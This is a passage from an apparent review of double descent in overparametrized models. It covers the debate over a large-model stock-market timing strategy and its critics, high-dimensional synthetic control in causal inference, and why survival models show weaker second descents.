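Suppose the predictors contain no information. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the correction is σ²/(γ − 1). With a thousand features per data point, this is only about 0.001σ², because slopes close to zero are enough to reproduce every training return. Test error shows a real second descent, peaking at the threshold and then falling towards the error of the historical average. It never falls below that error, so the best model has no features.

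The random waves are strongly correlated, so their slopes shrink less than this formula suggests. Even so, test error in the experiment followed the same course, and the ridgeless model ended with a squared error 1% to 2% higher than that of the historical average. Guo and colleagues also compared three trading strategies, one that holds the market, one that uses the historical average as its forecast, and one that uses the ridgeless model:

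| Period | Sharpe ratio, market | Sharpe ratio, historical average | Sharpe ratio, ridgeless | Correlation of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

Once they accounted for the market and the historical average, the ridgeless strategy had no significant remaining return in any period. When they chose λ each month by testing candidates on the latest month in the window, they picked the largest candidate penalty 48% of the time. They also replaced the real predictors with blocks of predictors from randomly chosen other dates. The Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43, the same as with the real predictors when λ was chosen the same way.

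These correlations come from a model with an intercept, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. In the original design, the ridgeless strategy's correlation with the historical-average strategy is only 0.36 before 1975 and 0.44 after. It also earns a return that neither benchmark explains, with a t-statistic of 1.88 over the full period, which is some evidence but short of the usual standard. Guo and colleagues argue that the missing intercept distorts the original results, because the waves hardly change within 12 months and so act as a substitute constant. When they centred the features to prevent this, still without an intercept, the ridgeless Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18. The penalised linear model that had matched the 12,000-feature one had a correlation of 0.98 with the historical-average strategy.

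### Relationships that change over time

All the theory so far assumes that the relationship in the training data still holds when the forecast is made. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, let the true coefficients change between training and forecasting. When the features have equal variance, this change adds its squared size to the excess risk below the threshold, but only n/p of that amount above it. A very large unpenalised model is therefore little affected by the change, but only because it learned little of the original relationship.

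They also repeated Kelly and colleagues' strategy over separate 15-year periods. Its average monthly return ranged from 0.5% in 1975–1989 to 7% in 2005–2019, compared with 4% over the whole sample. Average returns also rise when the market does well, so these differences don't reflect forecasting skill alone, but they show how much the case for the strategy depends on the dates. Kelly and colleagues had found that the information ratio after 1975 was about half its earlier level, and in Nagel's version nearly all the gains came before the 1970s.

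### The defence

Kelly and Malamud replied to several critics in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). They argued, among other things, that Nagel's rule summarises their strategy and that Nagel could write it down only after studying the strategy, so it wasn't a benchmark investors already had. This is a fair reply to the claim that the strategy was useless, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the predictors. It also doesn't apply to the historical average, the older benchmark that Guo and colleagues use.

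They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones, and the strategy failed. Nagel objects that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, which removes the timing part of the rule. In Nagel's own test, the scrambled predictors kept the changing volatility, and the strategy still worked. Nagel's test is better for this question, although it can't rule out that volatility itself helps predict future returns.

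Another critic, Daniel Buncic, questioned how Kelly and colleagues averaged their results. They drew the random waves 1,000 times and averaged the performance of the resulting strategies. Buncic averaged the forecasts first, as an investor could, and found that performance no longer rose with the number of features. Kelly and Malamud answered that an average of many small models is itself a large model. They are right, since 1,000 models with different waves use 1,000 times as many waves. But the small models in the original comparison did badly partly because each relied on a single random draw.

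*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) argues that poor forecasts don't show that returns are unpredictable. Let L be the effective number of parameters at new inputs, as Curth and colleagues measure it, divided by n. Noise with variance σ² adds σ² to the test error through the test labels and σ²L through the training labels, so σ² is at most the test error divided by 1 + L. If a model with L = 0.5 has a squared error 20% higher than predicting zero, noise can make up at most 1.2/1.5, or 80%, of the variance of returns. Someone who knew the true relationship could therefore predict at least 20% of the variance.

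Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the variation in monthly US market returns is predictable, while the best existing models predict 1% or 2%. This would be an extraordinary finding, because by Kelly and colleagues' formula, an investor who knew the relationship could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.3. But the bound assumes that the noise has constant variance and is independent of the predictors, and stock returns are much noisier in some periods than in others. If a model puts its largest weights on returns from calm months, as Nagel found, the training noise adds less than σ²L, and the bound could be positive even if nothing were predictable. Even if the bound is right, a model may not be able to learn the relationship from 12 months of data.

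### What would settle the dispute

More US data won't help soon. A strategy's t-statistic is roughly its information ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 0.3 needs about 44 years to reach 2. Testing in other countries' markets would be quicker, if the researchers fixed the waves, the intercept and the method of choosing λ beforehand. The large model would have to beat the historical average, Nagel's rule and a penalised linear regression, not only an unpenalised small model. It should also lose its advantage in a placebo test that keeps the predictors' slow movement and changing volatility but removes their link to returns.

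A model that learns should improve with a longer training window. The market-timing strategy did best with 12 months of data and worse with 60 or 120. By contrast, Nagel points to work by Didisheim and colleagues on choosing among individual stocks, where the Sharpe ratio was substantially higher with 360 months of training data than with 12. Using thousands of stocks also gives the model many returns per month to learn from. These results are better evidence that a large model can learn something about returns, and Nagel accepts that large models will often beat small ones that leave out relevant predictors.

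On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case about the 12-month forecasts. The second descent does occur, but a very simple rule explains most of the largest model's gain.

### Comparison groups in causal inference

Large models have a stronger record in a different economic problem, estimating what would have happened without a policy. If a state raises its tobacco tax, the synthetic control method uses a weighted average of other states' cigarette sales to estimate what its sales would have been without the increase. The weights are chosen to best match the state's sales before the increase, and they must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Each comparison state adds a parameter and each earlier year adds a data point, so an analyst with many states and few years can often fit the past exactly.

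Spiess, Imbens and Venugopal (2023), in *Double and Single Descent in Causal Inference with an Application to High-Dimensional Synthetic Control*, tested whether analysts should stop adding comparison units once the weighted average fits the earlier periods perfectly. They found that adding more units continued to improve its predictions of outcomes. They also predicted wages by linear regression and found that models with many more features than data points could outperform simple ones.

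Extra comparison states can help by spreading the weights, which reduces the variance of the prediction. Suppose the taxed state used to sell 100 packs per person and two comparison states sold 80 and 120. Weights of a half each fit exactly. With two more states at 90 and 110, many sets of weights that sum to one fit exactly, and the set with the smallest sum of squares gives each state a quarter. If each state's later sales include an independent random shock with variance v, the shocks add v/2 to the prediction's variance with two states and v/4 with four.

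The word "single" in the title refers to synthetic control, where the error falls without a peak. This is because the weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. Their squares therefore sum to at most 1, so the weights can't grow very large at the threshold as regression coefficients do.

Spiess and colleagues' general explanation is that a larger model is an average of smaller ones. For minimum-norm regression with p > n, the fit with all p features is exactly a weighted average of the p fits that each leave out one feature. The fit without feature j has weight (1 − hⱼ)/(p − n), where hⱼ = xⱼᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹xⱼ and xⱼ is the column of X that holds feature j. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1 because the h's add up to n. Squared error is convex, so the error of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the errors. The larger model therefore does at least as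 well as the smaller models do on average, using the same weights.

This argument explains the second descent without assumptions about the noise or the distribution of the features. But it compares the larger model with a typical smaller one, not the best one. An analyst who knows which feature to drop can still do better by dropping it. The argument also applies only past the interpolation threshold, so it can't show that the error falls below its first minimum.

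### When the loss function changes the curve

Economists usually use squared error. Medical researchers often predict the time until an event such as death or relapse, but their data are incomplete because some patients leave the study or are still well when it ends. Survival models handle this by estimating how likely the event is at each moment, and are trained to make the observed pattern of events as probable as possible.

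*Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2025) tested four neural survival models at increasing sizes on artificial data. Training loss approached its lowest possible value in all four. Test loss for PC-Hazard, which treats time as continuous, rose to a peak and clearly fell again, but it settled above its first minimum. The second descent was weaker for DeepSurv, another continuous-time model. For Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR, which divide time into intervals, test loss dipped only briefly after the threshold, then rose sharply and kept rising. There was no practical reason to prefer the largest version of any of the four.

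Liu and colleagues trace the difference to whether parameters of limited size can attain the best training loss. Squared error reaches zero at ordinary coefficients, so training can find the smallest exact fit. Many losses based on probabilities only approach their minimum as the parameters grow. In classification with the logistic loss, a correct score of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a correct score of 10 gives 0.00005, but no finite score gives zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the parameters, and the model becomes more and more confident about new cases, including those it gets wrong.

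This can't be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers with a loss that has the same property, and the classifiers' test error still fell a second time. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. An overconfident classifier can still put most images in the right category, so its error rate can fall while its test loss stays high. Doctors who use a survival model, however, need accurate probabilities.
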